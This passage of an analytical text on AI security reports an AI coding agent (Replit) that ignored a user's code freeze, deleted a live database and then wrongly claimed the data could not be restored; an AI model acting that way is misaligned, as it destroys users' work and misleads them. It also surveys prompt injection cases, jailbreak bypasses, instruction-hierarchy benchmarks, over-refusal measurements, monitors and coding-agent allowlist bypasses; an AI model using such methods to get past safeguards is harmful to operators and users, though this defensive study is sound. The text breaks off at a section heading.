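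Tools for building agents without programming make the mistake easier, because the instructions may be the only part of the agent that its author writes. The security firm Tenable built a test agent for booking travel in one such tool, Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) reports that the agent disclosed customers' card details and booked a trip for $0, despite its instructions. An author who tests such an agent with polite, ordinary questions will probably see it follow every rule.

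### How often models follow the order

In July 2026, HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, published *IH-BENCHMARK*, a test of the instruction hierarchy. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) wrote 2,688 scenarios and ran each five times on 32 model configurations. In 499 scenarios, the user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. In another 1,824, the user sets an ordinary task, but a tool returns text that contains its own instruction, for instance in a product description. The other 365 contain no conflict and check whether the model can do the task at all.

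A model passes a conflict scenario if it follows the higher-priority instruction. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time, and the user over the tool's text 69.6% of the time. They passed more than 96% of the scenarios without a conflict, so the failures mostly weren't due to a lack of ability.

The averages differ a good deal by the kind of rule:

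| What the rule governs | System prompt over user | User over tool text |
|---|---|---|
| Topics and opinions | 93.8% | not tested |
| Permitted details of a tool call, such as its target | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Language, wording and layout | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Disclosure of information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Which tool actions are permitted | 71.0% | 77.7% |
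| Keeping to the user's task | not tested | 66.6% |

System prompts worked best at keeping an assistant on its subject, which was developers' original purpose for them, and worst at restricting which tools the model could use. Models obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. A developer who wants to prevent all tool use can leave the tools unconnected.

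Instructions hidden in tool text succeeded most often when they changed the form of the answer, such as its language. Models also resisted an instruction to misreport what the tool had returned only 45.4% of the time. They were better at refusing harmful actions, and resisted 94.0% of the time in a scenario where the hidden instruction was to close other customers' support tickets. A developer who tests only for forbidden actions could therefore fail to notice that an assistant gives its user false information.

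A model's score on one kind of test is not a reliable guide to its scores on the others. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every scenario with hostile tool text but followed the system prompt's rules about permitted tools only 81.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 followed those rules every time but let tool text change the form of its answer in about one case in eight. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users and 61.2% against tool text.

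Models follow rules more often when the wording is firmer. McCauley and colleagues compared plain statements of 99 rules with versions that also told the model to ignore attempts to override them. Average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. A third version, which also prescribed the exact refusal, scored 85.0%. To pass, a model had to give that refusal as well as keep the rule, so the lower score doesn't show that models broke the rule more often. Warnings about tool text raised compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%, but did almost nothing for the weakest models.

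In one respect, the test probably makes the models look more secure than they are. McCauley and colleagues generated the hostile text from templates, so nobody adapted the attacks to a model's replies, and each scenario gives the user only one turn. A perfect score doesn't show that a model is secure, which is the point Anderson made about failed break-ins.

### What training gains

Labs can train models to follow the hierarchy more reliably, but the training is easy to get wrong. A model that learns to refuse whenever a password comes up will score well on tests about protecting passwords, but will also refuse a customer who asks how to change his own. Grading is also difficult. If another language model does the grading, the model in training may learn to get high scores without following the rule.

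Guo and colleagues built their training set, published in March 2026, to avoid both problems. Each task has a simple rule from a high-priority role, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN private, and a short program that checks whether the response follows it. A second language model then writes a conflicting message for a lower-priority role. It tests the message on the model being trained and revises it based on whether the response passed, up to a fixed number of attempts. The attacks therefore have to improve as the trained model does. Some tasks are harmless requests that merely look forbidden, and the model fails these if it refuses.

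They used this method on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. Its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, including tests quite unlike the training tasks. It also complied better with a safety policy placed in the system prompt. The training did little harm to its other abilities. Its results in science and mathematics hardly changed, but it won 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model on everyday work questions, down from 71%, and scored somewhat lower on a measure of user preference.

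For a security boundary, the most important result is robustness against people who could adapt their attacks to the model's replies. Training raised it from 63.8% to 88.2%, which removed about two thirds of the failures but left a failure rate of nearly 12%. A shop might accept that rate for rules about its assistant's tone, but if the rule were a refund limit, Tom would have a fair chance of getting past it in a single afternoon.

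### Where the order breaks down

Kariyappa and Suh, of Nvidia, examined the reasoning that three models wrote before answering and sorted their failures to follow rules into three kinds. Sometimes a model missed or misstated the rule. Sometimes it noticed the conflicting instructions but gave priority to the wrong one. Sometimes it reached the right conclusion in its reasoning but broke the rule in its answer.

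A model can also state a rule in its reasoning and then break it. In one test, the system prompt contained a secret code and a rule against revealing it. The user asked the model to restate the system prompt in another form. The model wrote in its reasoning that the answer must not include the code, and then included it. Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reached its answer. Still, a developer who reads sensible reasoning about a rule can't assume that the model will follow it.

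A rule in a system prompt can also weaken as a conversation grows, unlike a limit set in payment code. Kariyappa and Suh placed harmless exchanges between the rule and the request that conflicted with it, and failures generally became more common as they added exchanges. In a small experiment with Google's Gemma 4, the system prompt required answers in English and the user eventually asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange and never after eight, although the rule was still in its input word for word.

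The same model spotted the conflict almost perfectly when that was its only task. Kariyappa and Suh therefore added a monitor, a separate pass in which the model only looks for conflicts or reviews a draft answer. The best version cut rule-breaking by 81–99%, depending on the model. For GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86% against fixed attacks but 45% against attacks that adapted to the monitor. Such a monitor is worth having as defence in depth, but it is still a language model reading text that an attacker may have written.

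Role markers have a further weakness, which researchers call role confusion. A model may judge who is speaking partly from how the text reads, so text that imitates a more trusted role can gain some of that role's authority even when its marker is correct. This is probably a side effect of ordinary training, in which system messages nearly always read like rules and tool results like data, so a model can learn to go by either the marker or the style. Guo and colleagues tested imitation system messages, and the trained model resisted them better than the original had. McCauley and colleagues likewise used tool text formatted to look as if it lay outside the tool's message. The model can't check a passage's source against the records of the software that assembled the transcript, because it receives only the transcript.

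### What Microsoft counts as a vulnerability

Microsoft has extended its servicing rules to AI. Its severity classification for AI systems states that extracting a service's system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability". Extracting another user's input is a vulnerability, which Microsoft rates important if the data is confidential. Microsoft therefore promises to protect what users type into an assistant, but not the instructions the assistant's developers wrote, including any password a business has put in them.

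Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what it achieves. In its example, the model wrongly ranks text from an untrusted source above the system prompt. If this lets an attacker take another user's data or act with that user's privileges, Microsoft rates the flaw critical when the victim doesn't have to do anything and important when the victim has to click something. Under Microsoft's bounty rules, leaked system prompts and injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker typically earn nothing.

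Under these rules, overriding the system prompt is a security fault only if the user reaches something that belongs to someone else. This is consistent with how Microsoft treats User Account Control, and it led to a similar argument.

In January 2026, the security engineer John Russell published four findings about Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, after Microsoft declined to classify them as vulnerabilities. According to TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection*, he had used direct and indirect prompt injection to reveal the system prompt, bypassed Copilot's limits on which file types users can upload, and run commands in the isolated Linux environment where Copilot works on files. Microsoft replied that he had crossed no security boundary, because the effects stayed within the user's own session and he had gained no extra privileges or access to anyone else's data.

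Some experts supported Microsoft, arguing that this behaviour is a known limitation because language models can't reliably tell instructions from data. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that indirect prompt injection is a risk whenever an attacker controls part of a model's input. Russell answered that other assistants, such as Claude, rejected the same inputs, so he considered Microsoft to have failed to validate what users send.

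Russell's comparison shows that Microsoft could make Copilot harder to manipulate, but not that a boundary had failed, since a rival's refusal may also be trained behaviour that another attempt would overcome. Microsoft has the better case on the commands, because an isolated environment is meant to let code run without harming anything outside it, and Russell didn't report escaping it.

The upload limits are less clear because users can't tell why Microsoft restricts file types. If the only reason is that Copilot handles some types badly, bypassing the restriction isn't a security issue. If the restriction is meant to protect a later part of the system from dangerous files, Microsoft needs to check the file itself. The argument about a user's own session also fits indirect injection poorly, because the person who plants the text in a document is usually not the person who opens it. Microsoft's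 rules treat revealing the system prompt this way as harmless, but an attacker could use the same method to do something worse, which Microsoft would then rate by the result.

Microsoft's rules are public and specific, so a company that reads them can tell that it shouldn't depend on a Copilot system prompt to protect anything. If it learns about Copilot from the product's refusals instead, it may well conclude that the system prompt does provide protection.

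### Instagram's support assistant

Meta let an AI support assistant help people recover Instagram accounts they were locked out of. In the spring of 2026, attackers used it to take over other people's accounts. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* describes how they asked the assistant to link their own email address to someone else's account, then reset the password. The victims reportedly included the Obama White House account, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force.

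Meta notified the state of Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people and lasted from 17 April to its discovery on 31 May, according to Gizmodo's *Meta says thousands of Instagram accounts were breached*. This Week in Security reports that accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, were not exposed to the attack. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that hijackings continued for a day after Meta announced a fix.

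In its notice, quoted in The Verge's *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta's AI chatbot*, Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path. The system failed to check that the email address in a reset request matched the one on the account. Press reports mostly described the chatbot as easy to fool instead.

If that explanation is right, no prompt rule failed. Meta hasn't said whether the assistant's system prompt contained any rule about verifying identity, and such a rule would have been a poor substitute for the check. The case is closer to that of Hardy's compiler, because the assistant had authority over every account and used it for whoever was asking.

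Moving a rule into code is not enough if some requests can bypass it. Meta's design apparently did put the check in ordinary software, where it belonged, but one route to a password reset skipped it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access, including when a new assistant provides another route to existing functions. A human support worker might have become suspicious when many strangers asked to change the address on a famous account. Designers who replace that worker with a model lose this safeguard, which may never have been in any specification.

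### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from users' descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it.

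In this case, a rule in the model's input did fail. Lemkin's instruction to the agent was a user message rather than a system prompt, but it worked the same way and had the same weakness. The agent had working credentials for the live database throughout the freeze, and the instruction was the only safeguard for the data.

Nobody was attacking Lemkin with hostile text, and he had repeated his instruction. Unix permission bits will always stop Nora from overwriting Tom's thesis by mistake. An instruction to a model makes an accident less likely, but Lemkin's case shows that it can't be the only protection for data somebody needs.

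Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan without changing anything. With the databases separated, an agent that ignores a freeze can destroy only the test data.

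## Refusal training as a barrier to dangerous help

Before a business deploys a model with its own system prompt, the model's developer trains it to refuse certain requests whatever the system prompt contains. Developers wanted a helpful assistant that would turn down plainly harmful requests, such as one for a working computer virus. When models could provide little that a criminal couldn't find elsewhere, an occasional failure to refuse was mostly an embarrassment. Some models can now give help that is hard to get anywhere else, and developers count refusals among the safeguards that keep this help from people who would misuse it.

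### How a model learns to refuse

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text, and it may continue a request for burglary tips as readily as one for a recipe. To turn it into an assistant, its developer trains it on example conversations in which the assistant answers ordinary questions and declines harmful ones, which makes similar replies more likely.

Examples can't cover every request, so companies add preference training. Workers compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the company uses that model's scores to train the language model to give replies people would prefer. A company can also write principles and have a model judge replies against them, so people don't have to read every reply.

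In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that crowd workers help improve its models by choosing between replies and trying to provoke bad ones. In the later stages of training, Anthropic trains the models toward the values written in Claude's constitution.

A model that refused everything would give no dangerous help, but nobody would use it. Companies therefore also test for over-refusal, or declining harmless requests. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 usually responded harmlessly to harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The two measures don't always improve together. Mythos 5.1 also rarely over-refused, but it gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

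### A refusal is a reply

A model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other reply, one token at a time, with no separate component blocking the request. If different wording makes a helpful answer more likely, the model may give one, and its training provides no second mechanism to block it. The refund limit in the shop's payment code, by contrast, applied even when the model had agreed to pay.

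Refusal training doesn't reliably remove what a model knows. Anthropic tests some dangerous abilities using a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which has no safeguards. A refusal from the public version is therefore poor evidence that the model couldn't have helped.

The model's decision can also depend on what users say about themselves, which it usually can't check. Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, an earlier model, so a newer model isn't always harder to persuade.

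### Refusal as a threshold

Signal detection theory describes an observer who must decide from uncertain evidence whether a signal is present. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out a version in which the observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. For refusals, the signal is a harmful request, and the model reports it by refusing.

If we scored every request by how harmful it looks, harmful requests would score higher on average than harmless ones, but the scores would overlap, since a chemistry teacher's question may look worse than a poisoner's. Wherever we set the threshold for refusal, the model will answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

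Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and FA (for "false alarm") the share of harmless ones that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Two quantities then describe the model's behaviour:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The statistic d′ measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refused both equally often would have a d′ of 0. The statistic c gives the position of the model's threshold for refusing, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

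Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. A model with a d′ of 2.4 and a c of 0.553 has a z(H) of 0.647 and a z(FA) of −1.753, so it refuses about 74% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses about 4% of harmless ones. If c falls to 0.302 and d′ stays the same, the model refuses about 82% of harmful requests and about 7% of harmless ones. It looks safer on a test that contains only harmful requests, though it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

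Whether that is a good trade depends on how many harmful requests there are. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests that touch on dangerous subjects, of which 100 are harmful. The lower threshold stops about seven more harmful requests but refuses about 265 more harmless ones. To stop the extra seven without any more wrongful refusals, the company would need a model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, with a d′ of about 2.65.

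### What a system prompt changes

The two values of c are averages from *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026), which tested whether an instruction in the system prompt makes a model better at recognising harmful requests or just more likely to refuse.

One study used 72 system prompts in eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking about unclear ones. Within each family, some prompts only named the priority, some gave explicit rules, and some added a default for doubtful cases. Thirteen models received the same requests under each prompt. The refusal analysis used ten models with downloadable weights, which received 600 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that looked sensitive. A language model that saw only the replies sorted them into six kinds, including refusals,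 clarifying questions and safe alternatives.

The average c was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models moved in the same direction. More explicit prompts also made models more willing to refuse. c fell from 0.506 with the vaguest prompts to 0.363 with those that included a default, while d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41.

The choice of family accounted for 8% of the variation in d′ that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 29% for c, and the direction of its effect on d′ differed from model to model. The choice of model affected d′ far more, with averages ranging from about 1 to about 4. A developer who wants better discrimination should therefore probably change the model before rewriting the prompt.

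These results also affect how to read a developer's own tests. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its website, claude.ai, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. The model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may have just refused more readily. Measuring how often it wrongly refuses harmless requests under the same instructions would help distinguish the two.

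Gupta and Tanwisuth could afford only 28 to 30 requests per prompt for the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, but only eight were unsafe, so a single reply could change a model's refusal rate on unsafe requests by 12.5 percentage points. The main effect on c held up in that comparison, but a ranking of the frontier models based on so few requests is unreliable.

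A reply that withheld the dangerous part and offered a safe alternative counted as not refusing, so a refusal rate of 74% doesn't mean the model gave harmful help on the other 26% of harmful requests. The labels were also uncertain. One person checked 105 replies from the frontier models and agreed with the label on 72. Most of the disagreements were about safe alternatives.

The requests came from fixed lists, and nobody rephrased one after a refusal, so the study measures how models respond to people who ask once.

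### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone who downloads them can run the model on their own computer, write the system prompt, and leave out any filter the developer recommends. They can also train the model further so that it stops refusing.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can alter them to remove its refusals, much as a process running as root could escape a chroot. Refusal training in such a model therefore fails Anderson's requirement that the check be tamper-proof. A high d′ means that the published model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones well, but it doesn't describe modified copies.

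Weaknesses in refusal training are also difficult to fix once a model has been downloaded. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard for every user at once and look for signs of misuse, but it can't do either for a copy on somebody else's machine. Refusals in a downloadable model still help honest owners, such as a school that wants an assistant to decline a pupil's foolish request, but they do little against an owner who wants the dangerous answer.

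Downloadable models also limit how long a closed model's refusals can matter. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cybersecurity as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. These refusals may therefore keep a given level of help scarce for months, which gives defenders time to prepare, but probably not for years.

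A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model has less to refuse. AISI tested this in October 2026 on downloadable models that work with proteins. It found the method effective and selective, though its effects may not survive further training.

### Classifiers and the safety margin

A developer that keeps its weights private can put other safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes refusal training as one of several mechanisms, none of which is a perfect defence alone, and calls the combination "defense in depth". Anthropic also considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

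The company particularly emphasizes classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine a conversation as it happens. If a request or a reply looks dangerous, the classifier blocks the response. Unlike a trained refusal, a classifier is a check, because it is separate from the model and can withhold an answer that the model was willing to give. Examining the reply helps catch requests that disguise their purpose, because a useful answer still has to contain the dangerous help.

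The user can't modify a classifier on Anthropic's servers but can sometimes fool it, because its input includes text that the user wrote or influenced. An attack must get past both the model and the classifier. If each missed 5% of attacks independently, only 0.25% would succeed. But the same disguise may work on both, so the true figure is likely to be higher.

A classifier also has a threshold. Anthropic's account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards sorts requests into four categories. Anthropic prohibits help with things like ransomware, and it also blocks high-risk work that has legitimate uses, such as penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. It would prefer to allow most low-risk work, such as searching for flaws that other tools can already find, as well as plainly harmless work like debugging.

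The classifiers block a large fraction of the low-risk requests and some of the harmless ones. Anthropic calls this the "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In signal detection terms, the company lowered the decision criterion, c, accepting more wrongful blocks so that fewer dangerous requests would get through.

Changing the rules can reduce wrongful blocks without moving the threshold. Opus 5, released in July, had nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5, but Anthropic let everyone use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocked searches of compiled programs, which attackers use more often. *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, notes that the share of tasks that set off the classifiers on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. Some of that drop may come from the new rule rather than from classifiers better able to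 tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Anthropic applied the same rule to Fable 5.1 in September. Because that model was more capable in cybersecurity, the company kept a wide safety margin, and the model's classifiers still triggered more often than Opus 5's. They produced fewer wrongful blocks than Fable 5's had at launch.

### One model, two products

A penetration tester and a burglar may ask for the same thing. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with whose permission. Because a burglar can claim to be a tester, neither the model nor a classifier can tell the two apart from the words of a request. Checking who holds the account lets a company distinguish them, at least roughly.

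Anthropic therefore releases one model, with identical weights, in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

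The two products use the same weights, so trained refusals alone can't account for the difference between them. That difference depends on which safeguards surround the model and who gets access. A user can't change either by telling the model a convincing story, though a stolen password would still let them in.

An account check is limited by what a company knows about its users. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

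### The bypass of June 2026

The government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that both models returned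 the next day.

Anthropic responded to this bypass much as a software company responds to a security fault. It has since opened a programme for researchers to report others, and is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft grades a bypass from 0 to 4 by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. Anthropic says it will immediately begin deploying preliminary countermeasures for the most severe class.

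This is more than Microsoft has promised for User Account Control, but it falls short of a security boundary. Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks and aims to catch the major ones first. Its new classifier lowered the success rate of one technique but did not close the flaw, as a correct patch would. Microsoft handles harmful content separately from security vulnerabilities.

On the draft scale, a bypass can also become less severe without being fixed, which would be unusual in a list of Windows flaws. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A bypass that got a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same bypass would be rated zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

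A refusal protects people by withholding help, so it works only while that help is hard to get elsewhere. By contrast, a flaw that exposes a particular customer's files is still harmful if other companies leak files too. Anthropic's approach to refusals is therefore reasonable, but it requires the company to keep measuring what other models can do.

### How long safeguards last

AISI measures safeguards partly by how long its experts need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brings together two years of tests. According to UKTN (2025), the report's main result on safeguards was that AISI needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, up from minutes in earlier tests. This was roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, and protection varied between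 companies.

Several hours of an expert's time is short compared with the life of a product, which is how long companies want the safeguard to hold. Measuring in expert hours also assumes that a person does the searching. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For an automated search, cost may be a better measure than hours.

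*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses tests to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for much less, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models.

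Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the 13 models in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, with a d′ of 4.08. Even allowing for the tiny sample, the contrast suggests that a model can do this very well when people ask plainly and still give in easily to someone who tries to get around its refusals.

### How much weight refusals can bear

The best argument for refusal training is that many would-be misusers aren't determined. Someone who asks for a dangerous recipe out of anger or curiosity will usually get a refusal and may go no further. For a more persistent amateur, getting past a better-defended model takes hours of skilled work or thousands of dollars. Each attempt on a hosted model can also leave a record. Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, so an attacker who needs hundreds of tries risks losing the account before one succeeds.

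These benefits are real, but they don't show that a model is safe to release. AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. The simplest kind is an argument that the model is unable to do serious harm, and AISI published a template for it in 2024. How often a model refuses to help build a weapon matters little if it is unable to help.

Some developers can no longer argue that their models are too weak to help build a weapon. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, so the case for releasing it to the public has to rest on safeguards. A safety case relies too heavily on refusals if it treats a high average refusal rate as proof that they will hold, because the danger is that one capable group succeeds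 once. Such a group could probably afford $14,000 for a jailbreak, and if it shared the jailbreak, the next group would pay almost nothing until the company blocked it.

This objection is decisive against a safety case built on refusals alone. It has less force against Anthropic's arrangement, which adds classifiers and account checks to the trained behaviour. But an attacker can look for words that fool both the model and a classifier, so a developer shouldn't count the two as independent defences. Checks on who may use the model add more protection, since they don't depend on how a request is worded.

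One way to test a safety case is to assume that the refusals fail completely and ask what would still prevent harm. For a hosted model, the remaining safeguards may include classifiers, vetted access, monitoring and the power to close an account. A developer that publishes its weights loses control of all four, so its safety case has to rest mainly on what the model can't do, even after someone has trained it further.

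## Tool allowlists and approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent can do serious damage even when no request it receives is one a model should refuse. Deleting a folder of old test results is routine, for example, but the same action could destroy a company's only copy of its accounts. The makers of these agents therefore put a permission check between the model and its tools. The check usually includes an allowlist and asks the user about some of the remaining actions. Often the allowlist only determines which actions run without a prompt, though many people take it for a limit on what the agent can do.

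### From the model's request to a running program

Suppose Nora asks Claude Code to find out why one of her tests fails. The model can't run anything itself. It writes a structured request that names a tool, in this case the shell, and gives the command it wants the shell to run. Claude Code, an ordinary program on Nora's laptop, reads the request and decides what to do with it. Anthropic describes six steps in that decision:

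1. Hooks run first. These are scripts that Nora or her employer has added, and they can reject the request.
2. Deny rules reject any request that matches them.
3. Ask rules send any request that matches them to a person.
4. The permission mode settles some of the remaining requests. One mode approves nearly all of them, and another passes many of them to a classifier.
5. Allow rules approve any request that matches them.
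6. If nothing has settled the request by then, Claude Code asks Nora.

Once the request is approved, Claude Code runs the command under Nora's account, so the kernel lets it access whatever she can. The command's output goes back into the model's input, and the model may then make another request.

Claude Code checks deny rules before allow rules, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. Anthropic says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. Untrusted text may lead the model to request a forbidden command, but it can't change the rules Claude Code checks the request against.

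A project Nora downloads may come with allow rules, which Claude Code normally ignores until she trusts the folder. It applies the project's deny and ask rules straight away, since those can only restrict the agent. But Nora can also install a "mod", an add-on that can approve requests her deny rules would reject. By default, mods can't do this on a machine with company-managed settings or under a Team or Enterprise login, but they can on a personal laptop with neither.

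### Three kinds of allowlist

"Allowlist" can mean a list of the tools an agent has, a list of the tools it may use without asking, or a set of text patterns that describe permitted shell commands.

Suppose Nora's company wants an agent that answers questions about its code. It can give the agent tools for reading and searching files and leave out the shell. The model may still write a request for the shell, but there is no shell tool to run. Claude Code's "tools" setting does this, and a deny rule containing only a tool's name also removes that tool. Anthropic recommends the same approach for subagents, which a main agent starts to handle part of a task.

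A list of available tools can be a security boundary if code outside the model enforces it and the maker fixes any bypass as a security vulnerability. The check only compares a tool's name with the list, so a person can analyse it completely, and the wording of a request can't change the result. Telling the model in the system prompt not to use a tool is much weaker, as HiddenLayer's test showed.

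The list has to cover every tool, however, and the remaining tools must not be able to do what the removed one did. Anthropic warns that removing Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages doesn't cut off the agent's internet access if it still has the shell. The "tools" setting covers only built-in tools, so if the company has connected its code-reading agent to an email service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the agent can still send email until someone denies that tool separately.

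A list of pre-approved tools works differently. Claude Code's setting for it has the name "allowedTools", which sounds like a restriction. Anthropic's command reference defines it as the tools that "execute without prompting for permission" and refers anyone who wants to restrict the agent to the "tools" setting instead. A tool that isn't on the pre-approved list remains available, and the permission mode determines what happens when the model asks for it:

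| Permission mode | A request that needs approval and isn't pre-approved |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user |
| Don't ask | Claude Code denies it |
| Auto | A classifier allows or blocks most such requests |
| Bypass permissions | Claude Code runs it, with a few exceptions |

Anthropic gives the example of a developer who pre-approves only the tool for reading files and then chooses the bypass mode. The agent can edit files and run shell commands anyway, so the list restricts nothing. In the "don't ask" mode, the agent can use only the listed tool and take actions that never need approval, such as read-only shell commands, which is much closer to what the developer probably wanted.

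Coding agents match shell commands against text patterns because the shell is a single tool that can do almost anything. Pre-approving every command would be reckless and asking about each one would be tiresome, so Nora might allow any command that starts with the name of her test program. But a text filter can parse a command differently from the shell that runs it. Anthropic calls patterns that try to limit a command's arguments "fragile". It says a deny pattern covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

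If a user forbids Claude Code to read a file, such as an SSH key, the rule covers the agent's file tools and the shell commands it recognises, but not a script it runs that opens the file directly. Anthropic recommends an operating-system sandbox for restrictions that must apply to every program.

These patterns are still useful against accidents. When nobody is attacking the model, it usually writes a command in its common form, so a rule against deleting files will catch most mistaken deletions.

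### Cursor's "best-effort" list

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Its *LLM Safety and Controls* describes the agent's allowlist as "best-effort, not a security boundary" and warns that prompt injection might bypass it. Yet the page's introduction lists restrictions on terminal commands among the "hard boundaries" that work regardless of the model's output. An administrator who reads only the introduction will think these restrictions are more secure than they are.

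Cursor's documentation is also inconsistent about .cursorignore, a file in which users list what the AI should not read. *LLM Safety and Controls* calls it a "convenience feature" and warns that agents might find ways to reach the ignored content. Cursor's *Agent Security* tells users to use it to block the agent's access to specific files.

In 2025, Cursor wrote that it did not consider the allowlist a security control and that bypasses might be possible, but it still fixed at least one bypass as a security flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) describes a flaw that let an attacker who used prompt injection run commands outside the list without the user's approval. It affected only people who had switched from approving every command to using an allowlist. The flaw was rated medium severity, at 6.4 out of 10, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3. This was a better response than Microsoft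 usually gives to User Account Control bypasses, but Cursor has not promised to fix future allowlist bypasses.

The forum post *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous* shows how a user can misread an allowlist. The user expected Cursor to block any command that wasn't on the list. But in the mode they were using, Cursor ran commands in a sandbox, and the list didn't determine which ones could run. The sandbox let the agent work freely inside the workspace, and the user had opened their entire disk as the workspace.

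Cursor has since changed its modes again. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, Auto-review, the recommended default since May 2026, runs allowlisted commands immediately, puts other shell commands in a sandbox where possible, and sends the rest to a classifier. Adding a command to the allowlist therefore exempts it from sandboxing and classifier review. Someone who thinks of the list as a safety measure may add entries carefully without realising that an empty list is safest.

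### Roots and annotations in the Model Context Protocol

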